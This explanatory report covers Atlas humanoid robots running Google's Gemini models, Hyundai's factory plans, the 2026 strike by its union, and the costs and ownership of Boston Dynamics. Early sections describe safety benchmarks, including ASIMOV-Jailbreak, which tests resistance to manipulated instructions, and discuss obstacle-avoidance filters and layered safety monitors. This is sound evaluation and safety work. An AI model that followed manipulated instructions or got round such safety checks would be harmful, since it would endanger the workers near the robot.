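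ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google introduced with version 2 in July 2026, tests the decisions a planner makes while the planner directs a VLA. Parada said it measures, for example, whether the planner refuses unsafe tool calls, and whether it predicts if a task is possible and asks a person for help when it is unsure. In the engine cover job, the planner should not order the hand into a slot where someone is fixing a clip. If the production order lists a cover that isn't in the bin, it should ask what to do.

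ASIMOV-Agentic is much closer to the work Google wants ER 2 to do on a robot than a question about a picture is. The launch posts describe the test's design but don't include a score. A chart from Hansen and Xu shows ER 2 beating ER 1.6 and other leading models on two other safety tests, one for obeying safety instructions and one for detecting people nearby. A plant also needs to know how often the best model still fails.

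How often a planner should ask for help is also hard to judge from a score. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends weighing the value of these requests against response time and the burden on people. A planner that asked about every part would probably be safe, but staff would soon start approving its requests without checking them.

In November, Google also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test of resistance to manipulated instructions, and separately reported resistance of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon and 82% for ER 2, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026).

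### Steering around a hazard

Version 2.5's hazard avoidance is meant to move the robot's arm around an obstacle when possible, which is a less crude response than stopping. Parada presents safety as one of the version's main improvements, along with dexterity and reliability.

Research on other models shows how developers can add this ability. *Zero-Shot Reactive Obstacle Avoidance for Generative Robot Policies* (2026) works with policies that turn noise into movements, like the one from the Toyota collaboration. While the computer removes the noise, the method also pushes the action chunk *A* away from obstacles. In simplified form, each push is

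*A* ← *A* + η∇*d*(*A*)

where *d* is the distance to the nearest obstacle, ∇*d* is the direction in which that distance grows fastest, and η sets the size of the push. The policy needs no retraining. On a UR5 industrial arm, the extra calculation took 2.46 milliseconds per chunk, about 1% of the time the first Gemini VLA needed to go from image to movement.

The paper lists jointed obstacles, soft obstacles and the shape of held objects as topics for further work. All three matter for Atlas in a factory, where workers' bodies are soft and jointed and the robot will often be holding a large part. Avoiding a fixed rack is therefore much closer to practical use than avoiding a worker's arm.

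People also move, and someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers almost 1.3 m in the 0.8 seconds that the earlier Atlas policy normally follows a chunk of actions. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) tested a safety filter with moving obstacles and updated their positions at every control step. The obstacles were chosen to move in a straight line and more slowly than the robot arm, so that a competent filter should succeed. A worker who turns around suddenly is harder to avoid than these obstacles were.

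The filter also has to exempt the object the robot is supposed to touch, or the hand could never grasp anything. The paper's method infers which object this is from the policy's attention to different parts of the image. If a worker is holding the object, the filter has to exempt the object but not the worker's fingers.

### From a benchmark score to a factory floor

Critics doubt that progress in the models brings a comparable gain in safety. On the day Google released version 2, David Reichwein, the founder of the company AI², argued in *The Qualification Doesn’t Transfer* (2026) that the capabilities of robots and the framework for their safety were moving in opposite directions. The difficulty in his title is real, because On-Device 2 can adapt to a new robot within hours, while a safety assessment applies to a particular robot doing a particular job. According to the US standards institute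 ANSI, the American standard for mobile robots has a separate part on the user's responsibilities in the specific place where the robots work.

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford were similarly critical in the journal Science Robotics. They consider efforts to align AI with human values "dangerously short" of what robots need, according to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026). One reason for concern is that a harmless sentence can describe a harmful action. "Put the box down" is dangerous only if someone's foot is underneath, which a filter for harmful language would not detect.

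Google's best reply is that conventional safety layers also miss hazards, and a model that understands the scene can catch some of them. This is a good argument for adding the model, but how much it helps depends on whether the layers fail independently. Suppose a certified detector misses one approach in 10,000 and the model misses one in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both fail only once in a million approaches. But if both rely on the same cameras and the rear handles block the view of the person, the model doesn't help. The planner and the VLA may also share mistakes, since Google derived the first VLA's backbone from the ER model.

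Benchmark scores reveal little about such shared failures, and they depend on the situations the designers chose. The survey, for example, treats results from IS-Bench, a test of safety in household tasks, as relative to the benchmark's tasks and its simulator or robot. A high ASIMOV score is decent evidence that a model understands common hazards, but it doesn't measure how often Atlas would meet an uncommon one in a particular plant.

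Even an excellent score would fall far short of what safety engineers expect. If people approach Atlas 30 times an hour and a model detects them 99.9% of the time, it misses someone about every 33 hours. Performance level d allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a rate about 30,000 times lower. The comparison is rough, because that level covers failures of the control system and most people whom the model missed would not get hurt.

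Field testing could in principle close the gap. To show with 95% confidence that dangerous failures happen less than once in a million hours, the partners would need about three million hours of operation without one. With 300 robots each working 20 hours a day, this would take 500 days, and the model would have to stay the same throughout. Google released version 2.5 103 days after version 2. To install new models at that pace, a plant needs a person detector and a safe stop that work the same way whichever model is running.

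## Hyundai's factories: training, timetable and union opposition

Hyundai plans to start using Atlas regularly in a car plant for the first time in 2028, so it has until then to settle such arrangements. In 2026, while the robot was still in training, Hyundai's Korean workers went on strike, partly over what will happen once the training ends.

### An early test with roof racks

Atlas practiced in a working car plant before the partnership with Google began. In October 2025, the electric prototype sorted roof racks at Hyundai Motor Group Metaplant America, near Savannah, Georgia. Boston Dynamics invited the CBS News program 60 Minutes to watch Atlas learn the work, and the report, *Boston Dynamics' AI-powered humanoid robot is learning to work in a factory*, aired in January 2026.

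Roof racks are a sensible choice for a robot new to factory work. They are long, stiff and easy to see, and a three-fingered gripper can close around one without fine finger movements. Sorting them is also a simple version of parts sequencing, since each car has to get the right rack.

Korea JoongAng Daily reported in a July 2025 headline that Hyundai's Georgia plant would use Atlas from October. Atlas was tested there that month, but not put into regular use. It sorted the racks without an operator, so the test was better evidence of autonomy than the walk across the CES stage. The test was weak evidence of reliability, because Boston Dynamics chose the occasion and has not published the number of attempts, the mistakes or the time per rack.

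### Training at the Georgia center

The training now takes place at RMAC, on the same site as the car plant. The center began pilot operation in June 2026 and full operation on 22 September (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US*). Atlas is learning to prepare materials for the plant's logistics and to sort parts into the order the line needs them.

On 30 September Boston Dynamics released a documentary it had made with Hyundai and Bloomberg's media studio. The Korea Daily's *Atlas Humanoid Robot* (2026) describes car bodies, parts shelves and workbenches arranged much as in a real plant. In one scene, Atlas bends in front of a car, grips a wheel and tire with both arms and lifts them. In others it carries parts away from a workbench or moves around a vehicle alongside a second Atlas, while researchers stand beside it and check monitors.

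The film is good evidence of what the trainers are working on, but not of how often the robot succeeds. It also doesn't establish that Atlas is safe around ordinary workers, because the researchers who get close to it know the robot and are watching it.

According to a Boston Dynamics announcement summarized in 凤凰网's *现代汽车计划部署2.5万台波士顿动力Atlas机器人，并建设年产能3万台的美国工厂* (2026), trainers control the robots by teleoperation. Le Fil Robotique's *Boston Dynamics vise un déploiement de 25 000 Atlas* (2026), an automated French digest, concludes that the robots at work there are not yet autonomous. This may go too far, because trainers would be steering some robots to record demonstrations even if others were already testing finished policies. The companies have not disclosed how the robots' time is split between recording and testing, or whether any of the policies is a Gemini model.

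A separate center makes sense because mistakes on a production line are expensive. At RMAC, trainers can drop a part on purpose, move a bin in the middle of a task or repeat the same grasp a hundred times without delaying production. Boston Dynamics plans to move the center into a new building on the site in 2027, with roughly ten times the space. If most of the extra space goes to mock workstations, trainers could record many tasks at once.

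### One part from demonstration to validation

Boston Dynamics has not published RMAC's procedure in detail, but its earlier work with Atlas gives a fairly good idea of how a task gets from a trainer to a production line. For the engine covers, staff first build a workstation with the plant's own bins, covers and rack, and a list of upcoming cars.

A trainer in a headset then steers Atlas through the job. The others keep changing the scene so that the recordings vary. With four colors of cover, ten bin positions and twelve slots in the rack, there are

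4 × 10 × 12 = 480

combinations. If the trainers record 200 demonstrations, at least 280 combinations are missing from the data, even before anyone changes the lighting. The network has to handle those by generalizing from the others.

The team discards poor recordings, labels the rest, trains the policy and lets it control the robot in the mock-up. When the policy fails, the trainers record how to recover, and the team retrains the policy. The trainers also recorded recoveries when the earlier Atlas policy could not handle a closed lid.

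Validation has to be a separate step, because engineers who keep fixing the failures they see will eventually tune the policy to those particular cases. In a fair test, they would freeze the software, include many of the 280 missing combinations, run Atlas for whole shifts at line speed, and count every human intervention. Boston Dynamics intends to verify performance at RMAC before Atlas goes to a production line, The Korea Daily reported.

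A good result in the mock-up might not fully carry over to the factory, where bins arrive half empty or with torn packaging and forklifts block the aisle. A cautious plant manager would start by having Atlas fill racks that a worker checks before they go to the line.

### Why sequencing comes before assembly

Hyundai is starting with sequencing, a job that tolerates mistakes fairly well. Apptronik's robots did a similar job in the Mercedes-Benz trial, and Audi also chose sequencing for Agile One.

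One reason is that staff have time to respond if the robot breaks down. Suppose a rack holds 12 covers, the line builds one car a minute, and Atlas stays two full racks ahead. Staff then have 24 minutes to restart the robot or take over before the line runs out of covers. A robot that fits the cover to the car has no such reserve, because the next car arrives a minute later.

Sequencing also needs less precision than assembly. A slot in a rack can be a few centimeters wider than the part, and someone can correct a cover in the wrong slot before it reaches a car. In assembly, a clip may have to meet its hole within a millimeter or so, and the robot has to feel whether the clip has locked. Pushing too hard can damage a nearly finished car.

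Many assembly lines also keep moving while people work on the car. If cars are 6 m apart and one passes every minute, the line moves at

6 m ÷ 60 s = 0.1 m/s

which sounds slow. But the policy from the Toyota collaboration normally followed each action chunk for 0.8 seconds, and the car would move 8 cm in that time. Software can predict most of this movement because the line's speed is steady. Hyundai could also begin with parts that workers assemble on a stationary bench, such as a door panel. Either way, the task needs more accurate control than putting a cover in a rack.

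The hands are another obstacle, because assembly often requires the kind of finger work that Google's version 2 did badly, and Atlas's new hand has been public only since October. Moving from the first sequencing job to the first assembly job in two years is therefore ambitious, although the models are improving quickly.

### The timetable

Hyundai has published dates for some stages and only a rough period for others. Everything from 2027 on is a plan.

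| When | What Hyundai and Boston Dynamics plan | What this requires of Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 (under way) | Training at RMAC, first product robots in use | Learn tasks in a mock-up under supervision |
| 2027 | Larger RMAC, key components ready for mass production | Perform equally well on many copies of the robot |
| 2028 | Parts sequencing at the Georgia Metaplant | Place the right part at the line's pace, shift after shift |
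| 2029 | First use at Kia's plant in Georgia | Adapt to another building, with other racks and parts |
| 2030 | Parts assembly | Fit parts precisely, with controlled force |
| "Next few years" | About 25,000 robots at Hyundai and Kia plants | Work with little help from engineers |

The 2027 goal for components comes from 권's October article. The 2029 date for Kia comes from Carscoops, which called both Georgia dates potential. Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to take over more jobs with heavy parts and repetitive movements, in addition to assembly, but has not set a date for this.

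Hyundai confirmed in a July strategy statement that it plans to start sequencing in 2028 and is targeting 2030 for assembly, according to 凤凰网. Both dates are unchanged since January, but the first sequencing job is still more than a year away, so the timetable has not yet been seriously tested.

The scale of the plan changed during the year. In May, four months after the CES announcement, The Korea Times reported a plan for 25,000 robots. eWeek's headline gave 2028 as the date, but Lee wrote in September of "the next few years". Lee's looser timing is more plausible, because 25,000 is about a hundred times the 200 to 300 robots that Playter planned in January to build. Carscoops' summary placed the robots in US plants, but Lee and 凤凰网 both describe a worldwide deployment, which would include Korea. Hyundai also plans a US factory that could build enough robots for this deployment.

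No published timetable found so far gives a date for Atlas at a Korean plant.

### A chip factory as the next test site

On 17 November Boston Dynamics announced that Atlas would also go to GlobalFoundries, which makes computer chips for other companies. According to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026), this will be the robot's first test outside the car industry, and no other chipmaker has tried a humanoid. Testing will start in early 2027 at GlobalFoundries' major sites, according to the article's text, although its headline and photo caption suggest that the robot is already there.

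The companies have not named any tasks. Part of the test is to find suitable ones and work out the requirements Atlas would have to meet. The robot would then begin training on a few specific jobs. This is a much earlier stage than the work at RMAC, where the first job is already clear.

GlobalFoundries has used Boston Dynamics' Spot robot at its plant in Vermont for more than four years. In Singapore, two Spots have walked about 900 km since April and carried out more than 90,000 inspections in the area that houses the chip plant's supporting equipment, with 99% of missions successful. That experience should help with maps, networks and safety rules. But it is little evidence of whether Atlas can do useful work, because Spot mostly looks at equipment and Atlas would have to handle things.

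In a chip plant, Atlas would also have to avoid shedding particles from its joints or padding near the production equipment, because dust can ruin chips. Its IP67 rating covers dust getting into the robot but doesn't measure how much it sheds. The supporting area where Spot works in Singapore may be an easier place to start.

As of January, Boston Dynamics planned to add customers in early 2027. The GlobalFoundries test fits that schedule but does not yet amount to an order. The company is also talking to businesses in aerospace, logistics, food and life sciences.

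### What Hyundai's union wanted

Many Hyundai employees first learned of the new Atlas when it was unveiled in January. Carscoops reported that their union in South Korea, which has about 39,600 members, responded that the robot would never take on a role without the workers' agreement.

Annual pay talks began on 6 May. Besides higher pay, the union asked for "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI" (Lee, 2026, *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*). It wanted assurances that new technology would not eliminate jobs or worsen working conditions. *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) described the demand as a veto over the robots. A veto is closer to the union's January statement than the wording Lee quotes, because a job guarantee would let Hyundai install as many robots as it liked, as long as it kept its workers.

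The union also wanted production workers to receive a fixed salary instead of hourly pay, which would protect their income if robots reduced their hours. With only a job guarantee, a worker who lost a quarter of their hours to a robot could keep the job but lose a quarter of their basic pay.

Most of the other demands had little to do with robots. The union asked for 30% of the previous year's net profit, a higher regular bonus, a later retirement age and the return of dismissed workers. *Hyundai strike* (Williams, 2026) reports that it also demanded an extra 149,600 won a month (about $108) in basic pay, the same amount that Kia's union requested.

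On 24 June, 34,371 members voted to authorize a strike. That was 87% of all 39,668 members and 92% of the 37,348 who voted, so reports give either figure (양 (2026), *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*).

### The strike and its causes

The first partial strike took place on 13 July. By 21 August the union had held 15 walkouts totaling 60 hours, according to *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 타결…성과급 400%+1270만원* (최, 2026). The last walkout lasted eight hours and was the first full strike in ten years. Both daily shifts took part in the walkouts, so the lines lost 120 hours.

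Industry sources put the lost production at about 55,200 vehicles and the lost sales at more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion), according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026). *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production* (Lee, 2026), in the same newspaper, gives a figure of more than 1 trillion won. The higher estimate fits the number of vehicles better, since it comes to about 42 million won ($30,000) per vehicle, while 1 trillion won would be only about $13,000.

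It is harder to determine how much of this was about robots. Lee names new technology as one of the key issues that held up an agreement. 최's list of the main disputes includes pay, bonuses, retirement and dismissed workers, but not robots. Williams overstated the robots' role by presenting the walkouts mainly as a strike against Atlas. Hyundai's workers had also struck the year before, when the product version of Atlas was not yet public. The robots probably made the dispute harder to settle, but it would very likely have happened without them.

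Management's main reply was that Hyundai needs robotics and physical AI (its term for AI that acts through machines) to stay competitive. Operating profit was down 30.8% in the first quarter after new US tariffs, and Chinese rivals were gaining ground. These pressures gave Hyundai a reason to cut production costs, but they also explain the workers' fears, because robots could reduce labor costs.

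### What the August agreement contains

The two sides reached a tentative agreement on 25 August. The published terms give the union much more on pay than on robots:

| The union's position | The outcome |
|---|---|
| No robot without the workers' agreement | Hyundai shares information on new technology, and both sides respond to changes jointly |
| Guaranteed employment in connection with AI | No guarantee, but 500 new production workers |
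| Fixed salary instead of hourly pay | Not mentioned |
| 149,600 won more basic pay a month | 100,000 won |
| Higher regular bonus | Postponed to the 2027 talks |
| Later retirement | Only if the law changes |

Members also receive a performance payment of 400% of monthly basic pay plus 12.7 million won, 15 Hyundai shares and smaller benefits. The union valued the whole package at around 40 million won (about $29,000) per member, according to 헤럴드경제 미주판's *현대차 노사, 올해 임협 최종 타결…찬성 62%로 잠정합의안 가결* (2026). Hyundai also dropped ten legal claims against the union.

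On 31 August, 61.55% of voters accepted the agreement. Many members did not vote, so this was only 48.4% of the whole membership, much less support than the strike had received in June.

Carscoops' *Hyundai Settles With Striking Workers Worried Robots Will Take Their Jobs* (2026) suggests that Hyundai's promise to share information transparently eased some of the workers' concerns. It may have, but nothing in the published terms prevents the company from going ahead with a planned robot if the union objects.

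Hyundai will hire 200 people for its Korean production lines in the second half of 2027 and 300 in 2028. 권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, report an analysis that interprets the agreement as a trade-off between the pace of factory automation and job security. The published terms support only part of that interpretation, since they don't limit the pace of automation. The 500 hires equal 1.3% of the union's membership, and some will fill gaps in the existing workforce, so total employment could fall.

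The union has limited leverage over Atlas for now because the first robots will work in Georgia. A strike in Ulsan would cost Hyundai a lot of money, but it wouldn't stop robots from filling racks near Savannah. The union will have much more leverage when Hyundai wants to bring Atlas into a Korean plant, but the two sides have put off that dispute.

### Kia's union settles without a strike

Kia, Hyundai's sister company, came close to a strike of its own. Its union demanded 30% of operating profit, a four-and-a-half-day week and retirement at 65, and 82% of all members voted in July to authorize a strike. *파업 하루 앞두고"…기아, 6년 연속 무분규 잠정합의* (송, 2026) reports that the union had planned partial walkouts for 26 to 28 August. The two sides settled the evening before the first walkout.

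They also signed a separate accord on preventing serious accidents and protecting jobs by making the company more competitive. It commits them to work together on job security and on responding to changes in the industry. Kia could cut jobs without clearly breaking the accord, because the two sides promised only to make an effort. On 28 August, 64.1% of those voting approved the pay terms and 63.1% approved the rest of the agreement, according to the Korean news site iNews24.

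Kia's union has also asked for a dedicated body to protect workers' rights as AI spreads, 凤凰网 reported, citing Interesting Engineering. The published outlines of the August accord do not mention one. Such a body could matter more than another general promise if it had the right to see plans early and delay them. Kia's Georgia plant is due to get Atlas in 2029, so there is still time to negotiate.

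### Will the robots create enough work for people?

Jaehoon Chang, a vice chairman of Hyundai Motor Group, has responded to fears of job losses by saying that the robots will still need people to operate, train and maintain them. According to The Decoder, Playter told reporters in January that it could be years before robots replace workers, and that people would have to manage and maintain the machines even then.

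Chang is right that such work exists. RMAC employs people to teleoperate Atlas, review recordings and watch the tests. In June, Boston Dynamics (2026) announced a $100 million project to turn a building in Waltham into a center for robotics and AI and expects to create 1,250 jobs by 2033.

The harder issue is whether there will be as many new jobs as the robots take over. As a rough illustration, suppose that all 25,000 robots work 20 hours a day at half a person's speed. Each day they would do the work of

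25,000 × (20 ÷ 8) × 0.5 = 31,250 eight-hour shifts

Suppose also that each robot needs ten minutes of human attention for every eight hours it runs. The people looking after them would work

25,000 × (20 ÷ 8) × (10 ÷ 60) ÷ 8 ≈ 1,300 shifts a day

or about 4% as many. The true figures could be quite different, but the new work would have to grow enormously to match the old. It would also shrink as the robots became more reliable. Training needs many people at first, but once a policy works, Hyundai can copy it to every robot that does the same job.

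Boston Dynamics' own sales argument supports the same conclusion. The company tells customers that most of them should earn back the cost of Atlas within two years. Fewer injuries and mistakes could provide some of the savings, but a robot that needed as much human work as it saved would be very hard to sell on those terms.

Hyundai will not necessarily dismiss 30,000 people. The robots would work in several countries, the company could reduce its workforce by not replacing people who retire, and higher sales could create other jobs. Atlas might also take over jobs that injure people or that plants struggle to fill. A slow reduction through retirement would harm current employees far less than layoffs, but it would still leave fewer jobs for the next generation.

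The 1,250 new jobs Boston Dynamics expects are in Massachusetts, and the trainers at RMAC work in Georgia. An assembly worker in Ulsan would benefit only if Hyundai created similar jobs in Korea and trained its current employees to do them. The published terms of the August agreement do not include a retraining program of this kind.

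## Ownership, money and competing partners

Hyundai Motor Group and its chairman, Euisun Chung, bear most of the known costs of Atlas. They own the company that makes it, cover its losses and plan to build a factory for it. Google's financial contribution is not public.

### How SoftBank sold its last shares

SoftBank still owned 9.65% of Boston Dynamics at the start of the summer. Its 2020 sale agreement with Hyundai included a put option, which let SoftBank sell its remaining shares to Hyundai if Boston Dynamics had not listed on a US stock exchange. The option was due to expire on 20 July 2026, according to *Hyundai Motor Group to take full ownership of Boston Dynamics* (Nam, 2026).

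News reports date the sale differently because they describe different steps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Hyundai to buy SoftBank’s last Boston Dynamics stake for $325m*, reported the plan on 19 June, and E-Daily wrote three days later that Hyundai companies were holding extraordinary board meetings about it. On 16 July Hyundai announced that SoftBank had exercised its option, but the group was still reviewing the purchase. Carscoops' July headline that Hyundai "now fully owns" the robot maker was therefore premature. The buyers completed the purchase by the end of September. According to Byun (2026), in *Hyundai Motor takes full ownership of Boston Dynamics*, a filing by Hyundai Glovis, the group's logistics company, made this public on 17 November.

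"Full ownership" here means that several Hyundai companies and one person own all the shares:

| Owner | Before the purchase | After |
|---|---|---|
| HMG Global (owned by Hyundai Motor, Kia and Hyundai Mobis) | 56.4% | about 62.5% |
| Euisun Chung, personally | 22.6% | about 25% |
| Hyundai Glovis | 11.25% | 12.47% |
| SoftBank | 9.65% | 0% |

The figure for Glovis after the purchase comes from the November filing. The other two figures are the planned shares that Lee (2026) reported in July in *Hyundai Motor chief to raise Boston Dynamics stake, fueling Nasdaq IPO prospect*.

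Hyundai did not announce the price. Korean media estimated it at 500 billion won, about $335 million at the time. The Glovis filing points to a somewhat lower figure, because Glovis paid 46.5 billion won for 1.08 percentage points:

46.5 ÷ 1.08 × 9.65 ≈ 415 billion won (about $310 million)

This assumes that all buyers paid the same price per share and that no new share issue affected the percentages.

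At that price, the whole company would be worth about 4.3 trillion won ($3.2 billion), roughly three times its value in the 2020 deal. But Lee put its market value at around 30 trillion won, which would have made SoftBank's shares worth 2.9 trillion. SoftBank chose to sell for a fraction of that, which is a good reason to doubt Lee's estimate. It isn't conclusive, because the filing also mentions call options, which give a buyer the right to buy. If Hyundai could have forced a sale at a similar price, SoftBank had little to gain by waiting.

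### Losses and a distant stock listing

Boston Dynamics lost 528.4 billion won (about $390 million) in 2025 and 1.76 trillion won over the five years from 2021, according to a Glovis filing cited in *보스턴다이나믹스 IPO 속도 조절…현대차, 아틀라스 ‘3만대 양산’ 먼저* (송, 2026). The 2025 loss was about three times the $130 million the company took in from Spot and Stretch that year.

A public listing of Boston Dynamics could help pay for Atlas, but it is probably years away. In September an unnamed senior Hyundai executive told Reuters that a 2027 listing "won't be easy", according to KSL's *Exclusive-IPO for humanoid robot maker Boston Dynamics unlikely in 2027, executive says*. An analyst at Meritz Securities expected it in 2029 or 2030, because Hyundai first has to gather operating data and improve the robots. Hyundai has never announced a date.

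Hyundai Motor's shares fell 51% between 1 June and 15 September, according to BigGo ファイナンス's *韓国のHyundai Motor株価、3カ月で半減…Boston DynamicsのIPOに支障、ロボット収益性に懐疑感* (2026). The article attributes the fall to delays in the robot business, but also quotes an analyst who mentions higher interest rates and the stagnating car business.

The most optimistic valuations assume very fast expansion. IBK Securities valued Boston Dynamics at 141 trillion won in 2030, assuming it would sell 65,000 robots that year. The planned factory can build 30,000. Even if those were all Atlas robots and every one sold, the company would still have to sell 35,000 Spot and Stretch robots, and it deployed only a little over 500 in 2025.

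Chung would gain a great deal from a successful listing. His quarter of Boston Dynamics would be worth 7.5 trillion won at Lee's valuation, but only about 1.1 trillion at the price implied by the Glovis filing. 권 (2026), in *현대차 미래 퍼즐 '보스턴다이내믹스'···100% 베팅 의미*, interprets the purchase partly as a step toward securing Chung's long-term control of the group. This is plausible because Chung could sell his Boston Dynamics shares to buy shares in other Hyundai companies, but he has not announced such a plan.

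### New management

Chief executive Robert Playter announced his departure about five weeks after the Google deal. The company said he was retiring, and his last day was 27 February (Wessling, 2026, *Boston Dynamics CEO Robert Playter steps down*). Jones (2026) reported in May, in *C-suite exodus at Boston Dynamics*, that the chief operating officer and chief strategy officer had also left, as had other researchers and senior engineers. Former employees said the board was frustrated by delays while competitors caught up, according to Gizmodo's *Hyundai Reportedly Demanding ‘Tens of Thousands’ of Boston Dynamics Robots ASAP*.

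Amanda McMaster, the chief financial officer, ran Boston Dynamics until October and reorganized the whole company about two weeks after taking over. Rohit Prasad succeeded her on 7 October. He had been head scientist for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, and in charge of Amazon's Nova foundation models, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu. That experience should help him judge whether Google's models are good enough and what replacing them would cost.

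Scott Kuindersma, who had led robotics research at Boston Dynamics, left in January and was expected to follow Aaron Saunders to DeepMind in June, according to the business directory Komo's *Who are Boston Dynamics's decision-makers?*. Such hires help DeepMind work with Atlas, but would also help it advise another manufacturer.

### A factory for 30,000 robots a year

Hyundai plans to build the robot factory as part of a $26 billion investment in the United States. Reuters reported that Hyundai wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year by 2028, while Chung said in April that the group would make up to 30,000 a year by 2030. Both can be true, because a new factory usually takes time to reach full output. Boston Dynamics referred to 30,000 "robots", which could include other models, but later reports usually treat them all as Atlas.

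Boston Dynamics was reportedly building around four Atlas robots a month in the spring, according to Tech Newsday's *Boston Dynamics under pressure as Hyundai pushes robot production ramp* (2026). The planned factory would have to build 2,500 a month. At the spring rate, the 200 to 300 robots that Playter wanted for data collection would take four to six years to build. Unless production has increased a lot since then, DeepMind's fleet must still be small.

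McMaster said that actuators make up about 70% of the cost of Atlas's parts and that Hyundai Mobis will supply them at cost (Estrada, 2026, *How Boston Dynamics is turning robots into a real business*). If each of the 56 degrees of freedom needs one actuator, building 30,000 robots a year would take almost 1.7 million actuators. The body uses only two types, which makes it easier for Mobis to produce them in large batches.

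Hyundai wants to make the actuators and joint gears 70% cheaper by 2030, according to Notebookcheck. If it succeeds and the other parts stay at the same price, the total cost of parts would fall to

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.51

of today's level, so about half. Notebookcheck doubts that cheaper actuators would be as durable, which matters because a worn joint can stop the whole robot.

Supplying parts at cost helps Boston Dynamics, but Mobis gives up the profit on them. Mobis would get some of the benefit back because it owns part of Boston Dynamics through HMG Global. Chung would also benefit through his personal stake, so his interests and those of Mobis's other shareholders are not identical. That difference is not evidence that anyone has acted improperly.

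McMaster also said that Hyundai had committed to deploying about 50,000 robots at Hyundai and Kia sites, twice the widely reported 25,000. Her figure may include Spot and Stretch, or Hyundai may have expanded its plan. Either way, a factory at full capacity could fill the order in ten to twenty months. After that, Boston Dynamics would need many outside customers or continued orders from Hyundai.

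### What Atlas costs and when it would pay for itself

Boston Dynamics has not published a price for Atlas. The best available figure comes from Esther Yim, an analyst at Samsung Securities, who said the company had briefed analysts at CES on an initial price of $130,000 to $140,000, with payback within two years. She thought the price could fall by up to half once production passed 10,000 robots, according to The Star's *Rise of the robots pits Hyundai’s Atlas against Musk’s Optimus* (2026).

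Other figures are much higher. BigGo ファイナンス quotes an analyst at Hanwha Investment & Securities who estimated about $450,000 per robot. The blog Live in the Future reports that Boston Dynamics promised to charge less than the two-year cost of two US manufacturing workers, or about $320,000. These figures need not conflict, because a robot built in small numbers can easily cost several times its planned selling price, and $320,000 is an upper limit on the price.

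If Atlas cost $450,000 to build and Boston Dynamics sold it for $130,000, the company would lose $320,000 on each robot, or $96 million on the first 300. The low price would make Atlas look like a good investment for Hyundai's car plants, while the losses would appear at Boston Dynamics. For the group, the cost of building the robot matters more than the price one Hyundai company charges another.

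The payback time in years is roughly

*T* = *P* ÷ (*s* × *r* × *W* − *C*)

where *P* is the price, *s* is the number of shifts the robot works each day, *r* is its output relative to a person's, *W* is the annual cost of one worker and *C* is the robot's annual running cost. The table uses these assumptions:

- The robot works two shifts.
- A worker costs $80,000 a year, the figure Samsung Securities used, according to the training company AI CERTs. A separate estimate for Hyundai's Georgia plant, from Live in the Future, is about $75,500 including benefits.
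- Maintenance, electricity and human help cost $20,000 a year. This is a guess.

| Price or cost | Half a person's output | Three quarters | Equal output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $130,000 | 2.2 years | 1.3 years | 0.9 years |
| $320,000 | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 2.3 years |
| $450,000 | 7.5 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |

At $130,000, Atlas would meet the two-year target if it produced just over half as much per shift as a person, so the company's claim is reasonable if it can sell the robot at that price. At $450,000, Atlas would miss the target even if it matched a person on both shifts.

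The calculation leaves out the cost of setting up the workstation and of mistakes that reach a car. The plant also saves money only if it needs fewer workers or makes more cars with the same number of workers. Live in the Future calculates a payback time of only eight months for a $130,000 robot because it assumes that the robot works at human speed for 20 hours a day and has no running costs.

If Google charged $10,000 a year per robot for its software, the payback time for a robot that does half as much work as a person would rise from 2.2 to 2.6 years. Nobody has published such a fee, and Google might prefer a share of sales or access to data.

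### Nvidia as a supplier and possible rival to Google

Nvidia supplies Hyundai and Boston Dynamics with computing hardware and simulation software. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, visited Hyundai's headquarters in Seoul on 8 June, where Nvidia and Hyundai presented a broader plan to turn AI for cars, factories and robots into industrial products. The plan also includes a $5.9 billion "AI Valley" in Korea, Constantin reported. Huang said the partners were "very very close" to industrializing robotics.

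Much of this is compatible with the Google partnership. Boston Dynamics needs fast processors for training in simulation, whoever makes the final model. If Atlas's onboard computer uses Nvidia chips, as The Decoder reported, a Gemini model running on the robot would have to run on those chips.

Nvidia develops GR00T, a family of robot models that can do the same job as Google's vision-language-action (VLA) model. Hyundai already works closely with Nvidia, which could replace part of what Google supplies. This gives Hyundai some bargaining power, even if it never installs GR00T on Atlas.

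### Google's work with Hyundai's competitors

Two of Google's other partners work with Hyundai's competitors: Apptronik works with Mercedes-Benz, and Agile Robots works with Audi. Google therefore has reasons to help three humanoid makers that all plan to use their robots first for parts sequencing.

Google's general improvements reach these competitors too. Apptronik's Apollo 2 ran versions 2 and 2.5 in public before anyone had shown a Gemini model on Atlas. If Google finds a better way to train vision-language-action models, Apptronik can benefit as much as Boston Dynamics.

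Hyundai may benefit from its rivals in the same way. Mercedes-Benz's brackets and bins resemble the parts Atlas has to sort, so a model that Google improved during that trial could give Atlas a better starting point. Whether Google is allowed to use the Mercedes recordings this way is unknown.

### Who may learn from the factory recordings

송 reported that Boston Dynamics plans to use data from RMAC and from working factories to improve Atlas. No public document states whether Google may use the same data for other robots.

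Chung has a strong reason to restrict it. In his New Year's address, he described the group's products and manufacturing data as "a powerful competitive advantage that global technology companies cannot easily replicate", according to Lee. Hyundai therefore probably insisted on some limit, but this is an inference from its interests.

A ban on passing recordings to competitors would not be enough, because competitors can gain the skills from a trained model without the recordings. Suppose a Gemini model learns from 1,000 demonstrations from Georgia how to free a cover stuck under another part. If Google then gives that model to Apptronik, Apollo 2 may get better at the task even though Apptronik never sees a picture of Hyundai's plant.

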